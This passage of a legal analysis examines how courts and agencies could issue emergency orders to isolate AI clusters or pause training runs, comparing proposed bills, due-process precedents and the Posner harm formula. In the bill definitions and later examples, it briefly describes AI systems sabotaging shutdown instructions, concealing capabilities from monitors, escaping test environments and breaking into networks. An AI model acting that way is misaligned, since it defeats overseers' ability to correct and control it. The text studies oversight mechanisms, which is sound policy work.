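An agency-first procedure has to satisfy constitutional due process, which usually requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government takes a person's property or liberty. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the general test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials reviewed written reports, and he argued that he should have had an in-person hearing first. The Court weighed what the individual stood to lose, how likely the procedure was to produce mistakes that better safeguards would avoid, and the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards. It decided that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough.

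In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a 1977 law that let federal inspectors order an immediate halt to a surface mine that posed an imminent danger to the public. Coal producers had objected that inspectors would shut mines by mistake and that mine operators got no hearing first. The Court reasoned that protecting health and safety is a strong reason to act quickly, that the law's criteria were specific enough to restrain inspectors, and that operators could seek relief soon afterwards. The Secretary of the Interior had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and an operator who lost could go to court. Some inspectors would make mistakes, but the Court thought this was true of any regulatory program.

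In the third case, *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the federal bank regulator suspended James Mallen, an Iowa bank president, without a hearing after a grand jury indicted him. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that, and the Court accepted the possible 90-day wait. It relied partly on the indictment, because an independent body had already found probable cause. An AI statute could add a similar check by requiring a licensed outside evaluator to confirm the danger in writing before an official acts, although this would delay the order.

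Together, the three cases suggest that Congress could let an official isolate a cluster or pause a training run before any hearing, if the danger was serious and the criteria were reasonably clear. The procedure after the order is more likely to raise constitutional problems. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after a drug test on one of his horses. The Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing but found the procedure defective because it did not assure the trainer a prompt hearing afterwards.

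The First Amendment could impose a stricter rule. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner challenged a state board that had to approve every film before its release. The Court held that the censor must go to court promptly and prove its case, and that any restraint before the judge's decision must be brief. A judge who saw an AI emergency order as a restraint on expression could apply the same rule. A statute that leaves the company to start the lawsuit would then fail. A procedure like the Clean Air Act's might survive, but probably not with a period as long as 60 days.

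### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main agency-first bill in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives' record of the *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). Lieu's draft text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) dates from ten days earlier.

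Under the draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of four things counts as a covered incident if it happens outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
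- unintended behavior by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Unlike a TRO, an order under this bill requires that an incident "has occurred." A judge considers what will happen if the court does nothing, while the Secretary only has to establish what has already happened. A past incident is easier to prove, but requiring one makes the orders badly timed. The Secretary could not issue an order based on convincing test results showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen, because no incident has taken place. An incident that ended last week would be enough, provided only that the response was proportionate to the incident's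 nature and immediacy. The bill's definition of loss of control is also very broad. Read literally, it covers many trivial cases in which an AI agent misunderstands its instructions.

The order may require the company to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The list does not mention pausing training or isolating clusters. It is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could try to order either one, but a company could reasonably argue that Congress had the deployed product in mind. The bill's definitions support that argument because they cover a company that offers its AI system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a model still in training has no customers.

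The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The order has no expiry date.

The 48-hour and five-day periods match those in the aviation statute, though the drafters may not have taken them from there. But the aviation petition goes to an independent board, while this one goes back to the official who issued the order. A Secretary who is busy or already sure of the decision can let the five days pass without reading the petition.

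The rule on silence does help the company in one way. Courts generally make a party that has asked an agency to reconsider wait for an answer before suing, so without the rule the Secretary could delay review by not answering. The 60 days are a deadline for the company, so it could file on the first day and ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order. Nothing in the bill forbids the court from doing so. But an appeals court works from papers and does not hear witnesses, so the company might never get to question the officials who judged its system dangerous.

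The bill keeps few of Rule 65's safeguards. It requires the order to be proportionate, and it makes the company preserve the model's weights and its records of the system's activity, which protects the evidence. It omits the neutral decision-maker, the attempt to give notice, the automatic expiry and the hearing at which the applicant must justify the restraint. The Secretary must report the reasons for the order to Congress, but the bill does not expressly require the order to give them to the company. Given *Barchi*, the lack of an assured hearing looks like the bill's weakest point, both legally and practically. Adding an expiry date and an independent reviewer would fix most of these problems without slowing the first order.

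### The FRONTIER Act

A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), comes much closer to a TRO. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the original version. The July text gives the Secretary of Commerce power over a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so it clearly covers a training run, at least for a model above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

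The danger must be an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order must describe the risk and the restrictions, and state what would end them.

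A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. To restrict the model for longer, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. The list of people the order binds also follows Rule 65.

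The July text does not require a judge to approve a provisional order. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the same department brings the case and decides it. No court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of training before a judge looked at the evidence. If the Secretary then let the provisional order lapse, the developer could never challenge it on the facts. An official who doubted the evidence might let the order lapse to avoid that challenge.

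The bill's emergency section would also be the only way any federal actor could restrict an advanced model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Federal lawyers apparently could not ask a judge for an ordinary TRO on the same ground.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text is still worth studying because its drafters copied much of the TRO's structure.

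### California, the SAFE AI Act and the Senate draft

Other proposals specify who acts first but give less detail about what follows. In November 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency wrote after consulting outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The report recommends that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The order would take effect at once and remain in effect while a court reviewed it. The report also recommends that companies prepare verified procedures for shutting down their own models, which would give an official a specific procedure to order.

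California's proposal keeps the TRO's speed and provides for judicial review, but "pending judicial review" could describe very different procedures. The order would resemble one under the Clean Air Act if the state had to file within a few days, or the one that grounded the 737 MAX if the company had to sue and the case took a year. The legislature would have to choose between these procedures and decide when an unreviewed order expires.

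The SAFE AI Act's bipartisan sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on November 19 that promises strong government oversight and due process. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." This keeps the TRO's requirement that harm be imminent, but unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it does not require an incident to happen first. The announcement does not commit the sponsors to an expiry date, an independent reviewer or a burden of proof, so it is unclear how much protection the promised due process would provide.

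By early December the sponsors had produced a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary of Commerce's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would take 18 months. This timing creates a risk that the Secretary could halt a model without evidence from government evaluators, since the bill might not yet have placed them inside the companies.

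Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it considers unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The plan keeps access to a judge, but the company would apparently have to start the case. The negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government and had published no text, so it was unclear whether the bill would keep the expiry date, the prompt hearing or any of the TRO's other safeguards.

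### Who has to go to court

Side by side, these procedures differ less in how fast the first order arrives than in who must bring the case to an outsider.

| Law or proposal | Who decides first | Trigger | First independent review | Expiry | Who must go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 13 | Federal judge | Danger of death or serious physical harm before normal enforcement could remove it | Before the order binds | 5 days for a TRO without notice | Secretary of Labor |
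| Aviation certificate orders | FAA | Air safety emergency | Safety Board, within 5 days of a request | None, but the Board must decide the appeal within 60 days | Pilot or airline (to the Board first) |
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | EPA, if a lawsuit would be too slow | Imminent and substantial danger | District court, once the EPA sues | 60 days, plus at least 14 if the EPA sues | EPA |
| FISA emergency authorization | Attorney General | Emergency that leaves no time for a court order | Special court, on an application due within 7 days | 7 days | Attorney General |
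| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | D.C. Circuit, if the company petitions within 60 days | None | Company |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | District court, after a final order | 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable) | Company |
| California report | State government | Emergency | A court, while the order stays in effect | Open | Open |
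| Senate draft | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Federal court, if the company sues | Open | Company |

The last column matters because many people who have a good case never bring it. A developer may depend on the same department for contracts, export licenses or approval of its next model, and may decide that a lawsuit is not worth the hostility. A small developer may run out of money before it can sue. If the agency has to sue, a judge sees the evidence even when the company would rather stay quiet. Rule 65 puts the same burden on the applicant. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the July FRONTIER Act includes this requirement, although it would not hinder the government in the first hours of an emergency.

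The best procedure also depends on what the order commands. The case for letting an agency act first is strongest when the order isolates a cluster during a live intrusion, because minutes matter, the isolation is usually easy to reverse, and an official can check some of the facts with the victim. If the order lapsed after about seven days, as under FISA, the agency would have time to prepare a case. The main reason to allow longer is that outside experts may need more time to examine the system.

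A pause in training is usually less urgent. The run may last for months, so waiting a day or two for a judge should rarely change the outcome. Officials are also most likely to be wrong about this kind of order, because they are predicting what an unfinished model will be able to do. A court-first procedure like section 13's seems better here, unless there is evidence that the model is about to escape or that the developer would move the weights if warned.

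Blocking a release should leave even more time, because the developer chooses the date and a statute can require it to tell the regulator in advance. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff, would go further and require approval before any advanced model is released. Under a licensing rule, the developer cannot lawfully release a model until the regulator agrees, so an emergency order to stop the release is usually unnecessary. But a release license does not address a model that is already dangerous inside the developer's own cluster, and someone would still have to issue an emergency order in that case.

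## Proving the emergency and weighing the two possible errors

Whether a judge or an official acts first, someone must decide how much proof is enough before there has been time to check it. Requiring too much will make some orders come too late, while requiring too little could let officials stop a training run on a rumor. American courts handle this trade-off with a four-part test and, occasionally, a formula, which can give opposite answers when the feared harm is enormous.

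### The four-part test

The modern version of the test comes from Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had sued the U.S. Navy over 14 training exercises off southern California. They argued that sonar injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. A federal judge let the exercises go ahead under six restrictions. The Navy accepted four but objected to shutting off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reducing the sonar's power in certain water conditions.

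The U.S. Supreme Court lifted both restrictions. Roberts wrote that an applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. The Court thought the lower courts had been too lenient in accepting a "possibility" of irreparable harm from applicants with a strong case. Judges also require applicants for TROs to show that irreparable harm is likely. In one of the 2025 cases that Goldberg describes, a judge refused to issue a TRO blocking the Department of Government Efficiency's access to agency data because the applicants had not shown irreparable harm, but left open the possibility of a preliminary injunction.

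"Likely" is a difficult standard for anyone seeking an order to prevent an AI catastrophe. An official who put the chance of a disaster this week at 5% would lose on a literal reading of *Winter*, even though that risk is alarming.

Roberts also thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in the same waters for 40 years, so this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. Government lawyers could use that remark against an AI developer, since the largest training runs are partly experiments. The environmental groups' legal claim, however, was only that the Navy had to write a study, and the Court saw no basis for halting the sonar training in the meantime. A developer that had failed to publish its safety framework could use the same argument against a pause in AI training.

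Some courts use a sliding scale, which lets a strong showing on one point make up for a weaker showing on another. In a common version, the applicant only has to raise "serious questions" about the merits if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor. Justice Ginsburg defended the sliding scale in her *Winter* dissent, noting that the Court had never rejected it, and federal appeals courts have disagreed ever since about how much of it is still valid. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, abandoned its version in 2009. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2011 that serious questions can still be enough, but only if irreparable harm is likely.

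A federal agency does not face an easier test just because it represents the public. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board must meet the same four requirements as a private party when it seeks an injunction against an employer. Congress can set a different standard for AI emergency orders, but it would have to do so clearly.

### Comparing the two mistakes

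In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf argued that a judge who has to rule in haste should try to minimize the irreparable loss of legal rights that a mistake would probably cause. Judge Richard Posner turned this idea into algebra in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and a distributor it had dropped. The judge should grant the order if

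P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the applicant is right, Hp is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the other side if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Harm to third parties also counts, on whichever side it falls.

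Posner offered the formula as an aid to thinking, not as a new legal standard, and acknowledged that judges usually cannot measure these quantities. The formula excludes losses that money could later repair, so a bond that fully covered the other side's losses would reduce Hd. The federal government posts no security, so an AI developer's losses would count in full unless a statute provided compensation.

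In an invented example, an official asks a judge to pause a training run on 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that train AI models, for 72 hours. Each chip costs $2.50 an hour, so the pause idles $18 million of computing (Hd). If the official is right and the judge refuses, the harm will be $50 billion (Hp). The break-even value of P is Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd), or about 0.036%, so a judge who followed the rule would grant the order if there was at least about a one-in-2,800 chance that the official was right.

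Idle chips are only part of the cost. A pause might also delay a product and give competitors time to catch up. If these losses came to $500 million, the break-even chance would rise to about 1%, which is still very low.

But the example makes the order too easy to justify, because it assumes that if the danger is real, refusing it makes the $50 billion loss certain. A real danger may not cause harm during any particular three days, and a pause may not prevent the harm. If this pause had only a 1% chance of averting the disaster, Hp would fall to $500 million. With the delay costs included, the official would need about a 51% chance of being right.

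| Invented case (72-hour pause) | Hp | Hd | Break-even P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle computing only | $50 billion | $18 million | 0.036% |
| Delay costs added | $50 billion | $518 million | 1.0% |
| Delay costs, and a 1% chance that the pause averts the harm | $500 million | $518 million | 51% |
| The same, but the harm is human extinction, priced at $600 trillion | $6 trillion | $518 million | 0.009% |

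The $600 trillion is Posner's own estimate, from a later analysis of the risks of a physics experiment. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), he valued each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future generations. With a number that large on the left side, a judge would have to grant almost any order an official requested.

Eric Johnson, a law professor, considers the extreme case in which the destruction of the Earth counts as an infinite loss. A probability of zero then gives an expected loss of zero, but a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite one. A scientist who says there is no significant risk could mean either probability. Calculations that use finite losses are not much more reliable. Posner had calculated that a collider on Long Island would leave society $100 million worse off once he included the risk of disaster. Johnson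 substituted guesses that were just as plausible and got a gain of $1.1 billion.

A developer could also put its own huge figure on Hd by arguing that a pause would let China take the lead in AI or delay a cancer drug. In *Winter*, senior Navy officers similarly swore that the restrictions would prevent realistic training against enemy submarines. The Court deferred to them, weighed the safety of the fleet against harm to an unknown number of animals, and did not consider the question close. Justice Breyer, who agreed in part, was particularly troubled that the trial judge had never explained why the Navy's sworn evidence was unconvincing. A judge who rejects an official's or a company's prediction about AI should expect to have to give reasons.

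### The hydrogen bomb article

Federal judge Robert Warren had compared the two mistakes in a similar way seven years before Posner published the formula. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin political magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of a draft article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials decided that parts of it contained secret weapons data and offered to help rewrite them. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a TRO. The government sued the next day, and on March 9 Warren heard both sides and issued the order.

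Warren planned the next hearing for a week later but moved it to March 26 at the parties' request so they could file more evidence. The government's legal claim was unusually strong, as his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) explains. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits people from disclosing data on the design of nuclear weapons if they have reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign country, and it allows the government to seek an injunction.

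The facts were harder to establish. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article described design ideas that had never appeared in public. The magazine argued that any diligent researcher could find the same information. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research.

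He then considered the consequences of being wrong. A mistaken order against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a mistaken refusal "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." Because of this "disparity of risk," he decided to issue a preliminary injunction. Before issuing it, he made a last-minute plea for a voluntary settlement, which failed, as *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* reported at the time.

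The claim that the information was secret soon looked weaker. A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter spent a week in public libraries and published an article on thermonuclear weapons. The magazine offered the article as evidence in its appeal, its editor, Erwin Knoll, said in a recording archived by MPR (1979). The injunction barred Knoll from telling the audience whether the article was accurate. The government abandoned the case that September, after other publications had printed the secret, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The injunction had lasted about six months.

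Warren's reasoning depended on the injunction keeping the information from other countries. If other people could work it out for themselves, the order prevented much less harm than he supposed, and the left side of the formula should have been smaller. Pausing one company's model likewise prevents less harm when a competitor is a few weeks from building something similar. The delay may still be valuable, and Warren argued that time itself can be critical with hydrogen bombs. But a judge should ask how much of the danger the order would remove.

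### The Large Hadron Collider

On March 21, 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued without a lawyer in federal court in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to switch on the collider, a 27-kilometer ring near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. Sancho and Wagner alleged that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or set off one of two other runaway reactions. They asked for a TRO and a preliminary injunction.

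In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the court never decided whether the danger was real. CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction over it, and the claim against the American agencies was only that they should have prepared an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on September 26, sixteen days after CERN sent its first beam around the ring. She ruled that American involvement was too small to bring the project under the environmental statute. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote in running the machine.

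An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the short decision. The judges held that speculative fear of future harm is not an injury, and that an order against the American government would not have stopped CERN. A Swiss court dismissed another suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights refused interim measures in a brief email that gave no reasons.

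Johnson argues that courts should be able to decide such a case on its merits, and explains why they would find it difficult. A judge cannot check the physics, and every expert is "afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives." American rules on expert evidence direct judges to ask whether anyone can test a theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. These questions are of little use when the only conclusive test might destroy the planet and the field itself wants to run the experiment. Johnson suggests that judges instead examine how reliable the scientists' assurances are:

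- how new the underlying theory is, and how often it has changed
- how likely the scientists are to have made a mistake in their data, calculations or assumptions
- whether groupthink could have kept doubts from coming out
- whether the people vouching for safety have a stake in the project

CERN did badly on several of these points. In 1999 physicists said that no collider would be powerful enough to make black holes in the foreseeable future, but by 2001 theorists had shown that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might be. CERN then relied on the argument that any black hole would evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned the theory. Only people with ties to CERN wrote the main papers behind the final assurance of safety.

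Johnson also uses an argument from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who point out that an expert's estimate of a risk is only valid if the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose an expert puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the expert's figure.

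Judges should put Johnson's questions to AI companies too, because the companies' safety claims depend on new methods and often come from their own staff. But bad answers would not be enough to justify an order. Nearly all advanced research involves new theory and experts with a stake in the work, so a judge who stopped projects for those reasons alone would stop most of them. Johnson's preliminary review went against CERN, although he thought disaster very unlikely, and the collider has since run for years without harming anyone. Answering the questions properly would also take documents and testimony, which a judge cannot gather in a day.

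### Limiting the power of large numbers

An applicant for an AI emergency order will probably have better evidence than Sancho and Wagner had when they sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists had no small black hole from an earlier collider to study, but AI systems leave logs and often fail in minor ways before they do anything catastrophic. A legislature can therefore require such evidence, so that applicants can't win every case by alleging an enormous hypothetical harm.

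The simplest limit is a floor on the likelihood of harm, like the one in *Winter*. The collider suit could not have met it. But requiring that harm be "likely" makes little sense for a three-day pause. In the invented example, a 10% chance of averting a $50 billion loss is worth $5 billion, nearly ten times the cost of the pause. A statute could set a lower floor, such as a substantial chance that grave harm will occur before both sides can be heard, and leave the judge to compare the two possible errors in cases that meet it. A floor would also spare judges from having to distinguish a 0.03% chance from a 0.3% chance, which nobody can do reliably.

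A legislature could also require an observed event. The AI Kill Switch Act takes an extreme version of this approach by requiring an incident, but a failed containment test or an unexplained transfer of weights could also count, so nobody would have to get hurt first. Johnson's account of two American bomb tests suggests what such a rule would achieve. In 1954 the scientists behind Castle Bravo left the behavior of one form of lithium out of their model. The bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted five, and the fallout killed a crewman on a Japanese fishing boat. An observed-event rule would probably not have prevented that test, because nothing had gone wrong yet. The same error made a later test, Castle Romeo, produce triple its predicted yield, but by then Bravo had provided the evidence the rule would require. Such a rule would therefore often fail to prevent the first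 accident of a new kind, but it could prevent a repeat.

The most useful limit is probably to match the length of the order to the strength of the evidence. Each hour of the hypothetical pause idles $250,000 of computing, so a mistaken one-day order would waste $6 million and a mistaken 45-day order would waste $270 million, before any delay costs. A judge could issue a one-day order based on a single credible log, but require confirmation from another source for anything longer. An applicant might try to get around this by requesting one short order after another, so each renewal should require new evidence.

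### What a sworn application should contain

Judges usually decide these applications from sworn statements, as Warren did, because there is no time to hear many witnesses. For an AI emergency order, the statement should come from somebody who has examined the system or its records. It should cover:

- **Logs.** The system and network records from before, during and after the event, with times, and an account of who extracted them and how.
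- **Evaluations.** The results of structured tests of what the model can do, including the exact version or checkpoint, the tools it had, the safeguards in place, and the number of failed attempts as well as successful ones.
- **Incident reports.** Reports from the developer, the victims or a government agency, with a clear distinction between what the witness saw and what others reported.
- **The forecast.** What the applicant expects to happen before a hearing, how likely it is, and how the order would prevent it.
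- **The cost of a mistake.** What the order would interrupt, and why a narrower one would not be enough.

Evaluations need the most careful explanation, because a report that a model "escaped" from a test environment could mean that it got out once in 500 attempts with its safeguards off, or in all 50 attempts with them on. Even a strong result shows only that the model can do something, whereas a log may show that it is doing it now. Logs alone may therefore justify isolating a cluster during an intrusion, but an application to pause a training run will usually have to rely on evaluations of earlier checkpoints.

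### Telling the judge about the other side's case

When only one side attends a hearing (an ex parte proceeding), the American Bar Association's model ethics rules require its lawyer to disclose every material fact the lawyer knows, including unfavorable ones. Most states have adopted these rules in some form. English courts are stricter in one respect, because they may cancel an order if the applicant left out something important, even if the full facts would have justified the order.

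An applicant for an AI emergency order should therefore tell the judge whether the model was taking part in an authorized test, whether the developer has already contained the problem or offered to pause, and whether other evaluators could not reproduce an alarming result. The judge also needs to know whether hospitals depend on the cluster, who paid for the evaluations, and whether another judge has already refused a similar order. After *Progressive*, it seems equally important to disclose whether a model with the same dangerous ability is already available elsewhere.

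The duty of candor is hard to enforce if the other side never sees the application. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the government's four FISA applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four, and some of the omitted facts undercut the government's suspicions. An AI company could at least point out omissions at the follow-up hearing, where the judge might impose sanctions.

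Under an agency-first procedure, the order takes effect before a judge hears any of the facts. In *Winter*, Ginsburg criticized a White House council for a "hasty decision on a one-sided record" after it excused the Navy from the usual environmental review at the Navy's request. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring the official who issues the order to list in it the main facts against it.

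### Getting technical advice within hours

Federal judges can appoint their own expert witnesses, but they usually give the parties notice and a chance to object first, and they still have to find somebody suitable. A judge can also consult a technical adviser, who explains the evidence without testifying. In *Progressive*, Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but decided it would only add to the conflicting opinions.

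That was probably true of the broad question of how dangerous the article was. But a panel might have been able to say whether a competent scientist could work out the secret from public sources. An affidavit quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* suggested that independent experts might well conclude that many scientists could. In an AI case, an adviser could similarly say whether the logs support the sworn statement, whether a pause would destroy any work, and whether disconnecting the cluster would stop the intrusion. A good engineer with access to the records could often answer these questions in an afternoon.

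The court would need to select its advisers in advance. Since 2015, FISA has required the surveillance court to designate at least five outsiders whom its judges can call on for legal or technical help. A similar list for AI could include specialists in network forensics, model evaluation and data-center operations who already had security clearances and had disclosed their financial interests. A judge could call two of them in the morning, arrange access to the logs, and have short signed answers by evening. If the company was not at the hearing, it should receive those answers with the order so it can challenge them.

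Finding neutral advisers would be harder, because many people who understand AI training well enough to advise a judge work for a developer, used to work for one, or have campaigned against them. In the collider case, Gillmor took into account a friend-of-the-court brief from three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek. But Wilczek had also co-written a safety review of the earlier collider on Long Island. The review originally put the risk of catastrophe below 1 in 5,000 on one set of assumptions, which he and his co-authors thought left "a comfortable margin of error." They changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems in their analysis.

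The judge could deal with this by choosing advisers with opposing sympathies. Warren proposed a similar panel for mediation in *Progressive*. It would have had two weapons scientists and two media representatives, chosen from names that both sides would submit, and a respected lawyer or retired judge as chair. The panel would have had 10 days to report, which is too long for an AI emergency. But two advisers who disagree about the dangers of AI could read the same logs and tell the judge by evening whether the model had broken into somebody else's network.

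## Defining the status quo and wording the order

Once a judge or official accepts that there is an emergency, the order must specify what the developer has to do. The traditional aim of an interim order is to preserve the status quo until the hearing. This is easy when the dispute is about a tree or a painting, which everyone can leave alone, but harder with a training run, which changes every hour. A lawyer could argue that the status quo is the developer's ongoing activity, in which case the run continues and the model may become more capable, or that it is the model in its current state, in which case the run has to stop.

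### Which state of affairs counts

Thirteen federal appeals judges argued about the status quo in the Tenth Circuit's *O Centro Espirita Beneficiente Uniao do Vegetal v. Ashcroft* (2004). A church had imported a tea containing DMT, an illegal hallucinogen, for its ceremonies. The government seized the tea, and the church won a preliminary injunction protecting its ceremonial use. The judges voted eight to five to uphold the injunction. They also voted seven to six to keep a rule that an applicant needs a stronger case for an order that would alter the status quo.

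The judges could not agree on what the status quo was. Courts usually look for the "last peaceable uncontested status existing between the parties before the dispute developed," a phrase Judge Michael McConnell of the Tenth Circuit quoted from a treatise. This test prevents people from changing the facts just before a lawsuit and then asking the court to protect the change. Judge Stephanie Seymour thought the status quo was the church's worship, while Judge Michael Murphy thought it was the enforcement of the drug laws. He reasoned that the church had described the tea on import forms as an herbal tea, and that nobody should be able to create a status quo by hiding what they are doing.

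For a training run, the status quo under this test depends on when officials first object. If they object a month after the run begins, the last uncontested status is a run in progress, but if they object the day before, it is an idle cluster. The danger is the same in both cases, yet a developer who starts early and quietly gets the better legal position. Murphy's argument would help against a developer who hid a run from a regulator entitled to know about it, but less against ordinary commercial secrecy, since companies rarely announce a run when it starts.

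Courts are also more cautious about orders that require an act than about orders that forbid one, partly because a judge may have to supervise the act. This distinction is a poor guide to how intrusive an AI emergency order would be. "Stop training" and "do not run another training step" have the same effect, although only the first sounds like an order to act. An order to save a checkpoint does require engineers to act, and somebody may have to check their work, but it mainly protects the developer.

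### When the status quo is doing the harm

The best-known warning against relying on the phrase "status quo" is in the Fifth Circuit's *Canal Authority of the State of Florida v. Callaway* (1974). The Rodman Dam, finished in 1968 as part of a planned barge canal across Florida, had flooded about 13,000 acres of the Ocklawaha River valley. Large hardwoods still stood on about 1,135 of those acres and were slowly dying. President Nixon halted the canal in January 1971, and federal agencies wanted to lower the lake to save the trees. The canal's supporters obtained a preliminary injunction that kept the water high. The judge who granted it regarded the lake as a status quo that would normally deserve protection. Government scientists later estimated that up to 120,000 trees could die.

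The appeals court sent the case back because the judge had used the wrong test. It saw no "particular magic" in the phrase "status quo," since every situation has one. An interim order should prevent irreparable injury, and if the existing situation is causing that injury, the court has to change it. Lowering the lake would interrupt boating and fishing, but the canal's supporters could refill it if they won. Nobody could replace the trees for decades. The court was concerned that the injunction might have been causing the irreparable harm it was supposed to prevent.

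An AI model that is breaking into other people's computers is similar to the lake, because leaving it connected preserves the status quo but lets the damage spread. If the cluster is isolated, the developer can reconnect it later. The Fifth Circuit also rejected the trial judge's concern that lowering the lake would look like the end of the whole canal project. A court should probably also reject a developer's argument that even a two-day pause would signal the end of its research.

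Judges who still give the status quo separate weight have some good reasons. McConnell argued that a court bears more responsibility for harm it causes by changing things than for harm it allows, and that a mistaken change disrupts people twice, when the court orders it and again when the court reverses it. People also feel losses more than missed gains. In one survey he cited, duck hunters would pay $247 on average to keep a wetland undeveloped, but those who already had the right to block development wanted $1,044 to give it up. He added that someone who has tolerated a situation for a long time may be exaggerating its harm. A regulator who received an alarming test report in April would have trouble presenting it as an emergency in October.

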